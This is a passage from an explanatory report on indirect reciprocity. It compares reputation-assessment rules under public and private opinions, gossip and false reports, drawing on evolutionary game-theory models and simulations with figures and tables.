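|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| Simple standing | 95% | 1.90 | 1.85 | 0.29 |
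| Stern judging | 95% | 1.90 | 1.72 | 0.29 |
| Shunning | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Shunning passes the stability test with donors helping only half the time, so stability is no guarantee of much cooperation.

Under simple standing, discriminators do better than unconditional helpers by only μc = 0.05. This advantage comes entirely from refusing the few players who are bad at any moment, so it shrinks toward zero as errors become rarer. Under stern judging, unconditional helpers also damage their own reputations, so they fall further behind. Glynatsi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the two rules against all 15 alternative action rules. Simple standing and stern judging have identical stability conditions, but deviants lose more on average under stern judging. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest this is why stern judging has done better in evolutionary simulations. Of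 the leading eight rules, the one that stayed stable over the widest range of errors gives the same ratings as Sugden's original rule.

The condition can also take in other kinds of error. Suppose donors who mean to help fail with probability e, and observers mistake a refusal for help with probability d, perhaps because defectors disguise what they did. For both simple standing and stern judging, cooperation is then stable if

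b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − d)].

With b/c = 3 and μ = e = 0.05, observers could mistake up to 61% of refusals for help before defecting became advantageous. Failed donations do little harm to reputations under simple standing. If 5% of intended donations fail and there are no other errors, about 95% of players still have good reputations, compared with none under image scoring.

### What an observer has to know

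*A tale of two defectors* noted that standing depends on information that image scoring doesn't need. To judge a refusal, the observer must know the recipient's reputation at the time. Suppose A refuses B while B is bad, and B then helps someone and becomes good again. An observer who looks up B's current reputation will wrongly condemn A.

Without a shared record of reputations, the observer has to work them out by tracing back through earlier refusals. Under simple standing, the search ends at the first act of help, because helping always earns a good reputation. Under stern judging, it continues, because helping is good only if the recipient was good. Donors in the worked example help in 95% of meetings, so an observer using simple standing needs the recipient's reputation only for the 5% that are refusals, which are also the cases that distinguish a defector from a discriminator.

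Simple standing can tolerate some mistakes about recipients. Suppose observers get the recipient's reputation wrong with probability r, in addition to the 5% assessment error. Some justified refusals then look unjustified, and the rating gap for donors who meet bad recipients rises from 0 to 0.90r. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping a bad recipient becomes the better choice once 2.7r exceeds 1, or r exceeds 37%. Above that level, as under image scoring, discriminators would do better by helping everyone.

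*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) argues that the leading eight may be too demanding for people to use in practice. All eight require observers to know the recipient's reputation, and six also require them to know the donor's previous reputation. The paper proposes a rule called Staying, under which observers judge a donor by their act if the recipient is good and leave the donor's reputation unchanged if the recipient is bad. Errors aside, this gives the same ratings as Sugden's original rule. Observers don't have to watch how donors treat bad recipients, but they must still know who is bad.

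Staying also makes it easier for cooperation to get started. With b = 3, c = 1 and 5% assessment errors, the equations in the paper imply that discriminators using any of the four rules in the first table must make up at least 37% of a population of defectors before they can spread. Under Staying they need less than 3%. The threshold is higher under simple standing and stern judging because a defector who refuses another bad defector gets a good reputation, and discriminators then waste help on that player. Under Staying the defector remains bad.

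### What the stability result takes for granted

In Glynatsi and colleagues' model, a rare deviant can choose whom to help but can't change how anyone is rated, so the stability test covers only 15 alternative action rules, and nobody can gain by misreporting. Universal refusal also passes this test, because if no donor pays attention to reputations, nobody has a reason to earn a good one.

The errors in the model are random and equally likely for every player. A false bad rating is especially harmful to its target under standing, because everyone can then refuse to help the target without losing their own good reputation. When such ratings are rare and random, each target soon recovers. If they kept falling on one player, that player might no longer gain from helping, even if the average error rate across the population stayed at 5%.

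Finally, the model assumes that all players share one opinion of each person, which Glynatsi and colleagues call a strong idealization. When an observer wrongly rates B as bad, everyone else adopts the mistake, so they all accept a refusal to help B as justified. If A alone held that opinion, the others would see A refuse to help a player in good standing. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* found that most of the leading eight fail to evolve once players form their own opinions from imperfect information.

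## When each agent keeps its own opinions

When opinions are private, a refusal that the donor thinks justified can look like plain defection to everyone else.

### How one misperception spreads

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all rate each other good. Ben helps Ana, but Cleo misreads the act and rates Ben bad. Cleo later refuses to help Ben, which the standing rule allows because she rates him bad. Ana still rates Ben good, so she now rates Cleo bad for refusing him. Ben and Cleo are each rated bad by someone, although both followed the rules as they saw them. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki use a similar three-person case to show how a single error leads to further disagreement.

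Whether a disagreement spreads depends on the assessment rule. Say Ana helps Ben while Cleo and a fourth agent, Dan, look on. Dan rates Ben good and Cleo still rates him bad. Under simple standing, helping always earns a good rating, so Cleo and Dan both rate Ana good and their disagreement about Ben doesn't spread to Ana. Under stern judging, Dan rates her good for helping a good recipient, while Cleo rates her bad for helping a bad one. If Ana had refused, their ratings would have been reversed, so they disagree about her whether or not she helps.

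Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, explain the collapse of stern judging in this way: the rule has no mechanism for repairing a difference of opinion. Two onlookers who disagree about the recipient will disagree about the donor too, unless one of them makes another mistake. Disagreement passes from recipient to donor, much as bad reputations do under image scoring. If all agents watch every act, start out in agreement and act once per round, then after t rounds any two of them disagree about a share

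½ − ½(1 − 2μ)^(2t)

of the other players. With μ = 0.05, that is 33% after 5 rounds and 44% after 10. In the long run it is half, as if each agent had formed its opinions by tossing a coin.

Uchida and Sasaki simulated 100 players who all started out good. On average 99% of them saw each act, and onlookers misjudged it 1% of the time. After 50 acts the players still agreed almost completely about who was good. After 5,000 acts, or 50 per player, their opinions looked random. Uchida and Sasaki also showed mathematically that half of all opinions end up good, however rare the errors, unless everyone sees every act and nobody misjudges any.

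### Good reputations when opinions are independent

The arithmetic is simplest if opinions are statistically independent, so that knowing Cleo's opinion of Ben doesn't help predict Dan's. This happens if only one onlooker sees each act, or if each onlooker judges a donor by a different act. Let g be the chance that one agent rates another good.

Under simple standing, a discriminator deserves a bad rating only when the donor rates the recipient bad and the onlooker rates the same recipient good. The chance of that is g(1 − g), so

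g = (1 − μ) − (1 − 2μ)g(1 − g).

With μ = 0.05, g is about 0.81. In 15% of meetings, a donor refuses someone whom the onlooker rates good.

Under stern judging, an onlooker also gives a bad rating to a donor who helps someone the onlooker rates bad. That doubles the last term of the equation and makes the solution exactly one half. If everyone starts out good, the share of good opinions falls to 74% after three rounds and 52% after five.

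Under image scoring, private assessment makes no difference to reputations, as Morsky and colleagues note, but half of them are bad even in public.

The table compares the four rules when nearly everyone is a discriminator, with b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.05. The payoffs are for one turn as donor and one as recipient under independent opinions.

| Assessment rule | Good opinions, public | Good opinions, independent | Discriminator earns | Unconditional helper earns | Defector earns |
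|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| Simple standing | 95% | 81% | 1.63 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| Stern judging | 95% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Shunning | 50% | 5% | 0.10 | −0.71 | 0.15 |

Discriminators don't earn the most under any of the rules. Simple standing does much better than stern judging, because the agents who out-earn its discriminators are unconditional helpers, not defectors. But if unconditional helpers become common, defectors can exploit them.

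### Why no cooperative rule is stable

The pattern in the table holds generally. Murase and Hilbe (2024) prove in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent.

Consider what Ana should do when she meets Ben and Cleo is watching. Ana's future help depends on Cleo's opinion of Ben, which she doesn't know. Her own opinion of Ben is no guide to it, because the two are independent. So helping improves her reputation by the same amount on average whether she rates Ben good or bad. That average is

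g × (rating gap when the onlooker rates the recipient good) + (1 − g) × (rating gap when the onlooker rates the recipient bad).

For simple standing with μ = 0.05, this comes to 0.81 × 0.90 + 0.19 × 0 = 0.73. With b = 3, helping anyone brings Ana 2.2 in later help at a cost of 1, so she should help everyone. Under stern judging, the two terms cancel, so helping brings her nothing and she should refuse everyone. In both cases, she doesn't benefit from treating good and bad recipients differently.

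The only exception is a rule under which a donor's expected return exactly equals the cost of donating. Generous scoring is such a rule, because agents forgive just enough refusals to make donors indifferent between donating and refusing. Any other strategy then earns the same as the residents and can spread by chance.

Murase and Hilbe extend the argument to longer memories and finer scores. An onlooker whose opinions are independent of the donor's cannot tell a discriminator who helps 81% of recipients from an agent who helps 81% at random, so no rule can reward one and penalize the other.

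The proof covers populations with at most two strategies, so it leaves open whether a mixture of three or more could last. Earlier studies suggest that simple standing can coexist with unconditional helpers when defectors are their only competitors. Nobody has shown that such a mixture would withstand a wider range of new strategies.

### When everyone sees the same act

When several agents see the same event, their opinions become correlated. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, worked out what happens when everyone sees every act but each observer may misjudge it. They track each player's "goodness", the share of the population that rates the player good.

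With μ = 0.05, the equations for simple standing produce three main groups. About 90% of players helped on their last turn, and 95% of onlookers rate them good. Between 4% and 5% refused to help a recipient with a high reputation, usually because of a private mistake, and only about 10% of onlookers rate them good. Another 4% refused to help one of these unpopular players, which 86% of onlookers accept. Overall, 90% of opinions are good, compared with 81% when opinions are independent and 95% when they are public. Simple standing recovers so well because helping resolves any earlier disagreement about the donor, and most donors help. Under stern judging, every player, even a defector, ends up rated good by half of onlookers, so reputations carry no information.

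In their later study of all 16 second-order rules, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that only simple standing, shunning, and a rule that rates everyone bad can be stable. Of the three, only simple standing supports much cooperation. Under shunning, donors help only about as often as onlookers make mistakes. Simple standing is stable only for a limited range of benefits. With 10% errors, it is stable at b/c = 3, but image scoring can invade it at b/c = 1.1, and a rule that rates everyone good can invade it at b/c = 20.

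Murase and Hilbe find a narrower range. In their model, when errors are rare, simple standing is stable only if b/c is between about 1 and 2. The difference seems to come from which newcomer each model considers. Murase and Hilbe's newcomer always helps, while Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's means to rate everyone good but sometimes errs, and then refuses to help a recipient whom most others rate good. With b = 3 and μ = 0.05, discriminators earn 1.80, the newcomer who errs earns 1.78, and the one who always helps earns 1.85. These differences are small, so the choice of model affects whether simple standing counts as stable more than it affects how much cooperation to expect in the short run.

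### The leading eight in simulations

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested the leading eight under harsher conditions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). In their simulations, 50 players could follow one of the eight strategies, help everyone or help no one, and they tended to imitate players who earned more. Each player saw a given act with 90% probability and misread it 5% of the time. In the standard case, the benefit of receiving help was five times the cost of giving it.

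For five of the eight strategies, including simple standing and stern judging, cooperation stayed low in every condition tested. The other three, including Sugden's original version of standing and Leimar and Hammerstein's version, could persist, but cooperation usually remained below 70%. Surprisingly, cooperation was highest when players switched to random strategies fairly often, between 1% and 10% of the time. At those rates, unconditional helpers coexisted for long periods with players using one of these two versions of standing.

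When the benefit of helping was between about 1.5 and 5 times the cost, neither unconditional helpers nor defectors could invade the third survivor. But a variant that differed only in not excusing good players who refused to help bad ones could invade it, so testing against only two rivals can be misleading.

Simple standing fails in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues but passes Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's test. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute this to a difference in what the two studies examine. They analyzed whether a rare newcomer can earn more than the residents in a very large population, while Hilbe and colleagues measured how often strategies take over a small population, where chance plays a large part. The simulations are probably the better guide for a group of a few dozen AI agents.

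Two other studies help explain why some of the leading eight cope better than others. According to *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, under private assessment a good player who helps a bad recipient, as Ana helps Ben, must stay good. Otherwise, helpful players keep losing their good reputations with onlookers who disagree with them about the recipient. Only half of the eight meet this requirement. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, let reputations vary continuously and also found that how observers judge this kind of help largely determines how fast a population recovers from a single disagreement.

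### Finer scores

When the only possible ratings are good and bad, a single misreading can change a player's rating from good to bad. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, replaced the two ratings with private scores from −5 to +5. Each act that is good under a given rule adds a point, each bad act subtracts one, and players count as good if their score is 0 or higher.

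If Ben has a score of 5 with Cleo and she misreads one act, his score drops to 4. Cleo still helps him, so Ana doesn't see a puzzling refusal. Suppose Ben always deserves a good rating and Cleo misjudges 5% of his acts. Each score is then 19 times less likely than the score one point higher, and Ben's score is below zero less than once in 40 million observations.

In simulations with finer scores, 5% errors and 90% of acts observed, players following any of the leading eight came to see each other as good. With two-valued ratings, only two of the rules, Sugden's version of standing and Leimar and Hammerstein's, kept more than 80% of their followers' opinions of each other good. Finer scores also made players better at recognizing defectors.

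The drawback is that onlookers respond more slowly, so a player with a score of 5 can refuse six good recipients in a row before an accurate onlooker stops helping. Opinions can also stop changing under strict rules. Under the harshest of the eight, the population settled into one of two lasting states, in which the rule's followers either thought well of unconditional helpers or thought badly of all of them.

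### Several observations before judging

An agent can also watch two of a player's acts before rating the player, and give a bad rating only if both look bad. Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) studied this approach, which they sum up as "look twice, forgive once".

With independent opinions and μ = 0.05, this change raises the share of good opinions from 81% to 99.7% under simple standing, and from 50% to about 99.7% under stern judging. Disagreements seldom start because a mistaken bad rating now requires two unlucky observations in a row. The share of good opinions about defectors falls to about 10%, from 22% under simple standing and 50% under stern judging, because onlookers now rate few recipients bad and so excuse few refusals.

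Forgiving a single bad act is still open to abuse. With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators under simple standing earn 1.99. An agent that refuses 15% of recipients at random, regardless of reputation, earns 2.05, because onlookers rarely see it refuse twice in a row. This fits Murase and Hilbe's result that agents agree nearly everyone is good but still cannot tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Agents must also observe the same player repeatedly, which may be difficult in a large and changing population.

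### Forgiveness

Forgiving some bad acts seems an obvious way to repair undeserved bad reputations. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, tested two forms of forgiveness with the leading eight. An onlooker could sometimes give a good rating where the rule called for a bad one, or a donor could sometimes help a recipient it rated bad.

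Both kinds of generosity increased cooperation when everyone followed the same strategy. Their effect was much smaller when that strategy had to compete with unconditional helpers and defectors, again in populations of 50 with 5% errors. The five strategies that had failed without generosity also failed with every combination of the two kinds. Of the three that had survived, two did best without generosity and only Sugden's version of standing benefited from it. That strategy did best when donors helped about 8% of the recipients they would normally refuse. Even in the most favourable case examined in detail, players used it less than 30% of the time.

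Generous ratings backfire because each onlooker forgives at random. If Cleo forgives a defector and Dan doesn't, they now disagree, just as if one of them had made a mistake. Generous ratings reduced cooperation even in simulations where everyone saw every act correctly. Helping a recipient whom the donor rates as bad is less harmful because the donor's opinion doesn't change, but some of the help goes to defectors.

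This is consistent with the earlier result on generous scoring. Under that rule, onlookers ignore the recipient's reputation, so disagreement about recipients does no harm.

### Gossip that brings opinions together

The remedies so far make agents' private judgements more forgiving or more accurate. Gossip changes how much those judgements agree. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculated how much gossip a population needs.

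In their model, agents first form opinions from independent observations. They then gossip for T rounds. In each round, every agent picks another at random and adopts that agent's opinion of, say, Ben. Two agents pick the same source with probability 1/N in a population of N, and their opinions of Ben then have a common origin. The chance that this has not happened after T rounds, counting back through each chain of sources, is (1 − 1/N)^T. For a large population this is close to e^(−τ), where τ = T/N is the gossip duration. So

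disagreement after gossip = disagreement before gossip × e^(−τ).

At τ = 1, gossip removes 63% of disagreements. In a population of 100, this takes 100 rounds of gossip, or 10,000 adopted opinions about each player, before anyone makes a new observation.

A single shared source brings agents into agreement much faster. Suppose the agents pick one agent at random, and each adopts that agent's opinion with probability Q. Any two agents both adopt it with probability Q², so a fraction Q² of disagreements disappears. The two kinds of gossip are therefore equivalent when τ = −ln(1 − Q²), and τ = 1 corresponds to Q ≈ 0.8.

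For stern judging, Kawakatsu and colleagues derived the critical duration τ* above which neither defectors nor unconditional helpers can invade. If donors never fail to help when they mean to, and x stands for b/c, it is

τ* = ln[(2 − x / (x − 1/(2(1 − μ)))) × x / (x − 1/(1 − 2μ))].

The benefit must also satisfy the condition for public reputations, b/c > 1/(1 − 2μ). Murase and Hilbe derived the same critical duration and showed that it also protects against every other action rule. With μ = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

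| b/c | Critical duration τ* | Disagreement that gossip must remove | Required chance of consulting a single source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 66% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 44% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 12% | 34% |

A population that only just meets the condition doesn't cooperate very much. At b/c = 3 and τ = 0.22, 61% of opinions are good and donors help in 61% of meetings. At τ = 1 the figure is 88%.

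Simple standing follows a different pattern, needing more gossip as the benefit of help grows. By Murase and Hilbe's conditions, at b/c = 3 it needs a gossip duration of 0.92 before discriminators do better than unconditional helpers, about four times as long as stern judging needs. At b/c = 5 it needs 1.44. A larger benefit makes a good reputation more valuable, so agents are more tempted to help everyone to be safe. Too little gossip is less serious than under stern judging, though, because at these benefits the first agents to invade are helpful ones.

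Gossip also has to reach the whole population. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) divides a population into equal groups that agree internally but don't share opinions with each other. With b = 2, c = 1 and 2% errors, adding groups quickly lowered the average reputation under stern judging and shunning until defectors could invade. Simple standing kept defectors out with any number of groups. Stern judging kept them out with more groups when agents interacted more within their own group, because donors and onlookers then agreed more often about recipients.

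More agreement doesn't make opinions more accurate. When agents copy the opinion of a random agent, the expected share who rate a player good stays the same during the gossip. If 90% of agents rate Ben good and then gossip for long enough, there is a 90% chance that everyone ends up rating him good and a 10% chance that everyone rates him bad. Discriminators can still function when everyone shares a mistake, but if they all wrongly rate Ben bad, they refuse to help him until someone sees him act again.

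### Learning agents that share opinions

The agents in these models follow fixed rules and copy successful strategies. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) instead studied agents that learn by trial and error while the network they use to share opinions keeps changing. Each agent rates those it observes, then replaces each opinion with the average opinion among agents within a set distance. Opinions stay private if that distance is zero, and the whole population shares them if it is unlimited.

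In one experiment, 15 agents played 1,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in randomly drawn groups of five. This game resembles the donation game, except that both players in a pair choose at the same time. The agents learned to defect when there were no reputations, but cooperated in about 95% of rounds when there were. How far opinions spread made little difference, perhaps because each agent met so many others directly.

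It mattered more in a game called Harvest, where ten agents gather apples that grow back only if some remain nearby. Agents can also temporarily remove each other from play. Without reputations, the agents stripped the orchard, and their average return fell to about 50 apples each. With reputations, the average rose above 110, and it was highest when everyone shared opinions. But apples were spread less equally when everyone shared opinions, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation could not escape it and the others kept removing it from play. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gains and avoided much of the inequality.

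These results are weaker evidence for indirect reciprocity than they may seem. Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation to its reward, so agents had a reason to seek a good reputation even if nobody treated them better for it. A reputation ranges from −1 to +1, while defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gains an agent only 1 point per round. The reward also used the whole population's average opinion, even when agents didn't share their opinions. The experiment does show that how widely gossip spreads can affect who benefits from cooperation as well as how much agents cooperate.

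Wu and Silva assume that agents report their opinions truthfully, but note that strategic agents might spread false assessments of competitors or hide unfavourable information about themselves. The other results on gossip described here rest on the same assumption. In the calculation of the critical duration, an agent that consults a peer receives the peer's actual opinion. Uchida and Sasaki assume that any rumour reaching a player is correct.

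## When ratings can be lies

An agent that sends a false report may have one of four aims.

- It praises itself. A defector tells newcomers that it always helps.
- It praises an ally. Ben refuses to help Cleo, and Ana, who does well when Ben does, reports that he helped.
- It slanders a rival. Ben helps Cleo, and Ana, who competes with him for other agents' help, reports that he refused.
- It retaliates. Ben rates Ana bad because she refused him, and she rates him bad in return, although he has always helped.

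False praise does harm by giving good ratings to agents that refused to help, while slander and retaliation do harm by giving bad ratings to agents that helped.

The threat of retaliation also suppresses honest reports. A rater gains nothing directly from giving a refuser a deserved bad rating. If the refuser retaliates with a false bad rating and the next donor relies only on that rating, the rater loses an act of help worth b. So an agent that expects retaliation does better to keep quiet or falsely rate the refuser good. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* (Wu, Számadó and colleagues, 2021) mentions that people face a similar risk, because targets who find out who spoke badly of them may punish or ostracize the gossiper.

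### How many false ratings cooperation can bear

Say that raters slander a donor who helped with probability s, and whitewash one who refused with probability w. The helper then gets a good rating with probability 1 − s and the refuser with probability w, so the rating gap is

1 − s − w.

A percentage point of slander (s) shrinks the gap as much as a percentage point of whitewashing (w). Helping still leaves the helper better off only if b times the gap exceeds c, so s + w must stay below 1 − c/b. This limit is 2/3 when b/c = 3 and 4/5 when b/c = 5.

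If both kinds of false rating occur at the same rate μ, the condition is the same as for honest mistakes, 1 − 2μ > c/b. The share of false ratings must then stay below a third when b/c = 3, below 40% when b/c = 5, and below 45% when b/c = 10. The limit stays below half however large the benefit is, because ratings that are wrong half the time carry no information. If observers also misjudge 5% of acts, the limit on lies falls only slightly, and liars who reverse whatever they believe can still make up 31% of raters at b/c = 3 and 39% at b/c = 5.

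These limits assume that lies fall evenly on everyone. Take 100 agents with b = 3 and c = 1, and let 10% of all ratings be false. If the false ratings are spread evenly, they leave a gap of 0.80, and helping brings in 2.4, more than the 1 that the helper gives up. But if the liars direct all of the false ratings at ten agents who always help, those ten get only bad ratings and have no reason to go on helping. Once they stop, the bad ratings are true, and anyone who checked afterwards would find no sign of a lie. Wu and colleagues note that false bad reputations can be self-fulfilling in this way.

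Slander and whitewashing also affect the population's payoffs differently. Suppose everyone is a discriminator under simple standing, with shared reputations and no honest mistakes. If raters turn 10% of good ratings into bad ones, donors refuse one recipient in ten, and the average payoff from one turn as donor and one as recipient falls from 2 to 1.8. Whitewashing at the same rate has no effect on payoffs as long as nobody refuses to help without cause. Once defectors arrive, it lowers discriminators' payoffs, because they help defectors they would otherwise refuse. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that biased gossip can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

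Lies accumulate when agents repeat what they hear. If each teller reverses the message with probability λ, the rating gap after k tellers is (1 − 2λ)^k. With λ = 0.1, the gap is 0.80 after one teller and 0.328 after five, just under the one third required for cooperation when b/c = 3. Honest agents in the chain don't stop this, because they pass on the lies they hear.

### A simulation in which lying can evolve

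All these calculations take the amount of lying as given, but *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) lets it evolve.

In a model by Ohtsuki and colleagues, players hold private opinions. Between rounds of the game, they ask random others about third parties and adopt whatever answer they get. Számadó and colleagues kept this procedure but allowed four ways of answering.

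| Reporting strategy | Report on a player it thinks good | Report on a player it thinks bad |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | good | bad |
| Always praise | good | good |
| Always condemn | bad | bad |
| Reverse | bad | good |

Each population had 100 players. At the start, 80% of them reported honestly and 80% followed the cooperative action rule, and the program assigned the rest at random. The cost of helping was 1, and the benefit took 17 values from 1 to 5. Számadó and colleagues ran each value 100 times, for a total of 1,700 runs per assessment rule. They counted cooperation as surviving if it was still above 5% after 10,000 generations. They then repeated the runs with 90% honest players and 90% cooperators at the start.

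| Assessment rule | Runs that survived, 80% start | Runs that survived, 90% start |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 96 (5.6%) | 107 (6.3%) |
| Shunning | 89 (5.2%) | 105 (6.2%) |
| Scoring | 2 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Stern judging | 0 | 0 |

A population whose donors help only 6% of the time would still count as surviving here. In some runs, cooperation could not have lasted, because helping creates no surplus at b = 1, and at b = 1.25 the initial liars already push the rating gap down to c/b or below. But cooperation also collapsed at larger benefits. Even if every surviving run under simple standing had a benefit of 3 or more, cooperation died out in at least 89% of the runs with benefits that large.

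The figures for scoring don't quite apply to image scoring as usually defined, because under scoring and shunning, cooperative donors in this model punish bad recipients instead of just refusing to help them. The donor gives up 1 to take 4 from the recipient. When Számadó and colleagues raised the damage to 6, shunning survived in 120 runs and scoring again survived in 2.

One explanation for the differences between the rules is how each treats donors who meet bad recipients. Under simple standing and shunning, such a donor's rating doesn't depend on what the donor does, which makes these rules less sensitive to false information than scoring and stern judging. Simple standing also depended most on the benefit. At low benefits it collapsed as fast as stern judging, and at high benefits it lasted at least as long as shunning.

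### Why honesty did not last

By the end of the runs, most players refused everyone, and the four reporting strategies appeared in random proportions. Számadó and colleagues attribute the random proportions to a lack of selection for honesty in the model. Sending a report does not affect the sender's payoff, and the sender never meets the listener again. Honest players and liars therefore do equally well on average, and their shares drift randomly.

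If the three dishonest strategies are equally common, two thirds of dishonest players misreport any given player. By the simple threshold, cooperation then fails once drift reduces honest players to less than half of the population at b/c = 3, or less than 40% at b/c = 5. When all four strategies are equally common, half of all reports are false and the rating gap is zero, so no benefit is large enough to sustain cooperation.

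Without mutation, a strategy that has no effect on payoffs and starts at 80% of the population would take over by drift in 80% of cases, so honesty would usually survive. But mutation keeps creating new liars, and 10,000 generations is long enough for them to spread by chance among 100 players.

Liars also ruin the gossip that was supposed to bring opinions together. Suppose 90% of agents rate Ben good, but 20% of agents report the reverse of what they believe. A random teller then calls Ben good with probability

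0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

After everyone has adopted such a report, 74% of opinions about Ben are good. After another round, 64% are, and the share keeps falling toward one half. Számadó and colleagues show that the less common opinion about a player tends to grow whether or not it is correct, so more gossip can't repair the damage.

These results may not fully carry over to other settings, because players in the model adopt every answer, even from a source that has misled them before, and a liar's own reputation never suffers. If listeners could catch liars and refuse to help them, lying would carry a disadvantage, and even a small one might be enough for selection to act against it. As a rule of thumb from population genetics, selection begins to outweigh drift among 100 players once one type has an advantage of about 1%.

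The model also overstates how well honest agents do because it assumes that reporters have no stake in whom the listener helps, and so gain nothing from slander. An agent that competes with Ben for help would gain by slandering him, and selection would then favour liars.

Számadó and colleagues accept that honesty could last if senders and listeners shared an interest, if signals carried a suitable cost, or if listeners could cross-check what they heard. They claim only that indirect reciprocity doesn't supply any of these by itself. The wrong kind of cost makes things worse, as in a model they cite by Suzuki and Kimura, where even a small cost of building reputations stopped a reputation system from evolving. They also doubt that cross-checking works in a large population where nobody meets twice, because other agents would have to believe whoever exposed a liar, and that accusation might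 also be a lie.

In *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, Hess and Hagen (2006) argue that speech takes so little effort that language could have evolved only if people were mostly honest, which implies that our ancestors had shared interests or chances to punish deception. That inference is reasonable for human groups, but it gives no reason to expect honesty in a population of strangers that lacks those conditions.

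### Reporters with a stake

Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption that reporters don't care what happens next. In their model a gossiper tells a listener whether a third player, the subject, is a cooperator or a defector. In the version closest to the donation game, the listener then helps the subject after a good report and refuses after a bad one. Let V_L be the gossiper's stake in the listener, meaning how much the gossiper gains for each point the listener gains, and let V_S be its stake in the subject. A good report costs the listener c and brings the subject b, so compared with a bad report it changes the gossiper's payoff by

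bV_S − cV_L.

The gossiper does best to send a good report if this is positive and a bad one if it is negative.

| Gossiper's stakes | Report that pays | Whom it lies about |
|---|---|---|
| None in either | neither | no reason to lie or be honest |
| Subject is an ally | good | defectors |
| Subject is a rival | bad | cooperators |
| Listener is an ally | bad | cooperators |
| Listener is a rival | good | defectors |
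| Equal, positive stake in both | good | defectors |

The top row matches the 2016 simulations. In the other rows, the gossiper's best report is the same whatever the subject has done, so it tells the truth only by coincidence. To be honest about everyone, the gossiper must have a larger stake in cooperators than in defectors. With b = 3 and c = 1, its stake in cooperators must be more than a third of its stake in the listener, and its stake in defectors must be less than a third of its stake in the listener. This could happen if the gossiper expects cooperators to help it later, because it would then lose something when they do badly.

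An ally of the listener would slander cooperators because, in a single donation, the listener always saves c by refusing. Wu and colleagues also analysed a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. In that game the listener needs accurate information about the other player, so a gossiper with a stake only in the listener is honest about both cooperators and defectors.

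In the donation game, a reputation system can give a listener's ally a reason to warn it against refusing a recipient in good standing. Under the standing rule, a listener that refuses such a recipient loses more in later help than it saves. But the listener's reputation depends on what onlookers think of the recipient, so if everybody believes a false rumour about the recipient, the ally would do best to repeat it.

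### Liars whose conduct gives them away

Listeners can defend themselves more easily when liars also defect. *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors* (Nakamaru and Kawata, 2004) simulated 39 strategies in a prisoner's dilemma between random pairs. One group, the liars, defected and claimed to be cooperative. Another group, the advisors, cooperated and started rumours about defectors.

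Although two given players seldom met more than once, liars could invade a population of advisors only if correct rumours were rare and false ones spread quickly. Conditional advisors, which passed on only the rumours they got from players who had cooperated with them, resisted invasion even under those conditions, but cooperators that relied on their own experience instead of rumours did not.

Trusting only those who have cooperated with you works here because every liar in the model is also a defector. This rule offers much less protection against an agent that helps everyone it meets and slanders its rivals, because such an agent looks like an ideal source of ratings.

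### Gossip as a deterrent

A reporter may also benefit from better treatment by its partners. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* (Pan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that people cooperate with gossipers to avoid becoming the subject of bad gossip, and that gossiping spreads because of this cooperation.

In Pan and colleagues' simulation, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Each agent either gossips or doesn't, and follows one of six rules for when to cooperate. "Opportunists" cooperate only with gossipers, and "exploiters" only with partners they can't easily take advantage of. The Stanford CDDRL research brief *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation* reports that 90% of agents ended up gossiping and 78% cooperated, although 57% were exploiters and 18% opportunists. When gossip spread information but did not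 deter anyone, gossiping failed to evolve because the gossipers' effort mainly benefited others.

This explains why agents would bother to report, but not why they would report truthfully. According to Stanford University (2024), cooperation thrived only when the gossip was accurate. Deterrence does give a reporter some reason to be honest. An agent that slanders every partner, or praises them all, gives none of them a reason to help it. Its reports have to depend on how the partner behaved, and partners have to know that they do. This incentive doesn't apply to reports about strangers, because the reporter can slander a rival without weakening the threat to its own partners.

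Reporting only some of the truth can also do harm. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, simulated agents that met random partners and told each new partner about the previous one. In some populations, agents always told the truth. In others, they always said that the previous partner had defected. In a third kind, they "vented", truthfully reporting defections but not mentioning cooperation.

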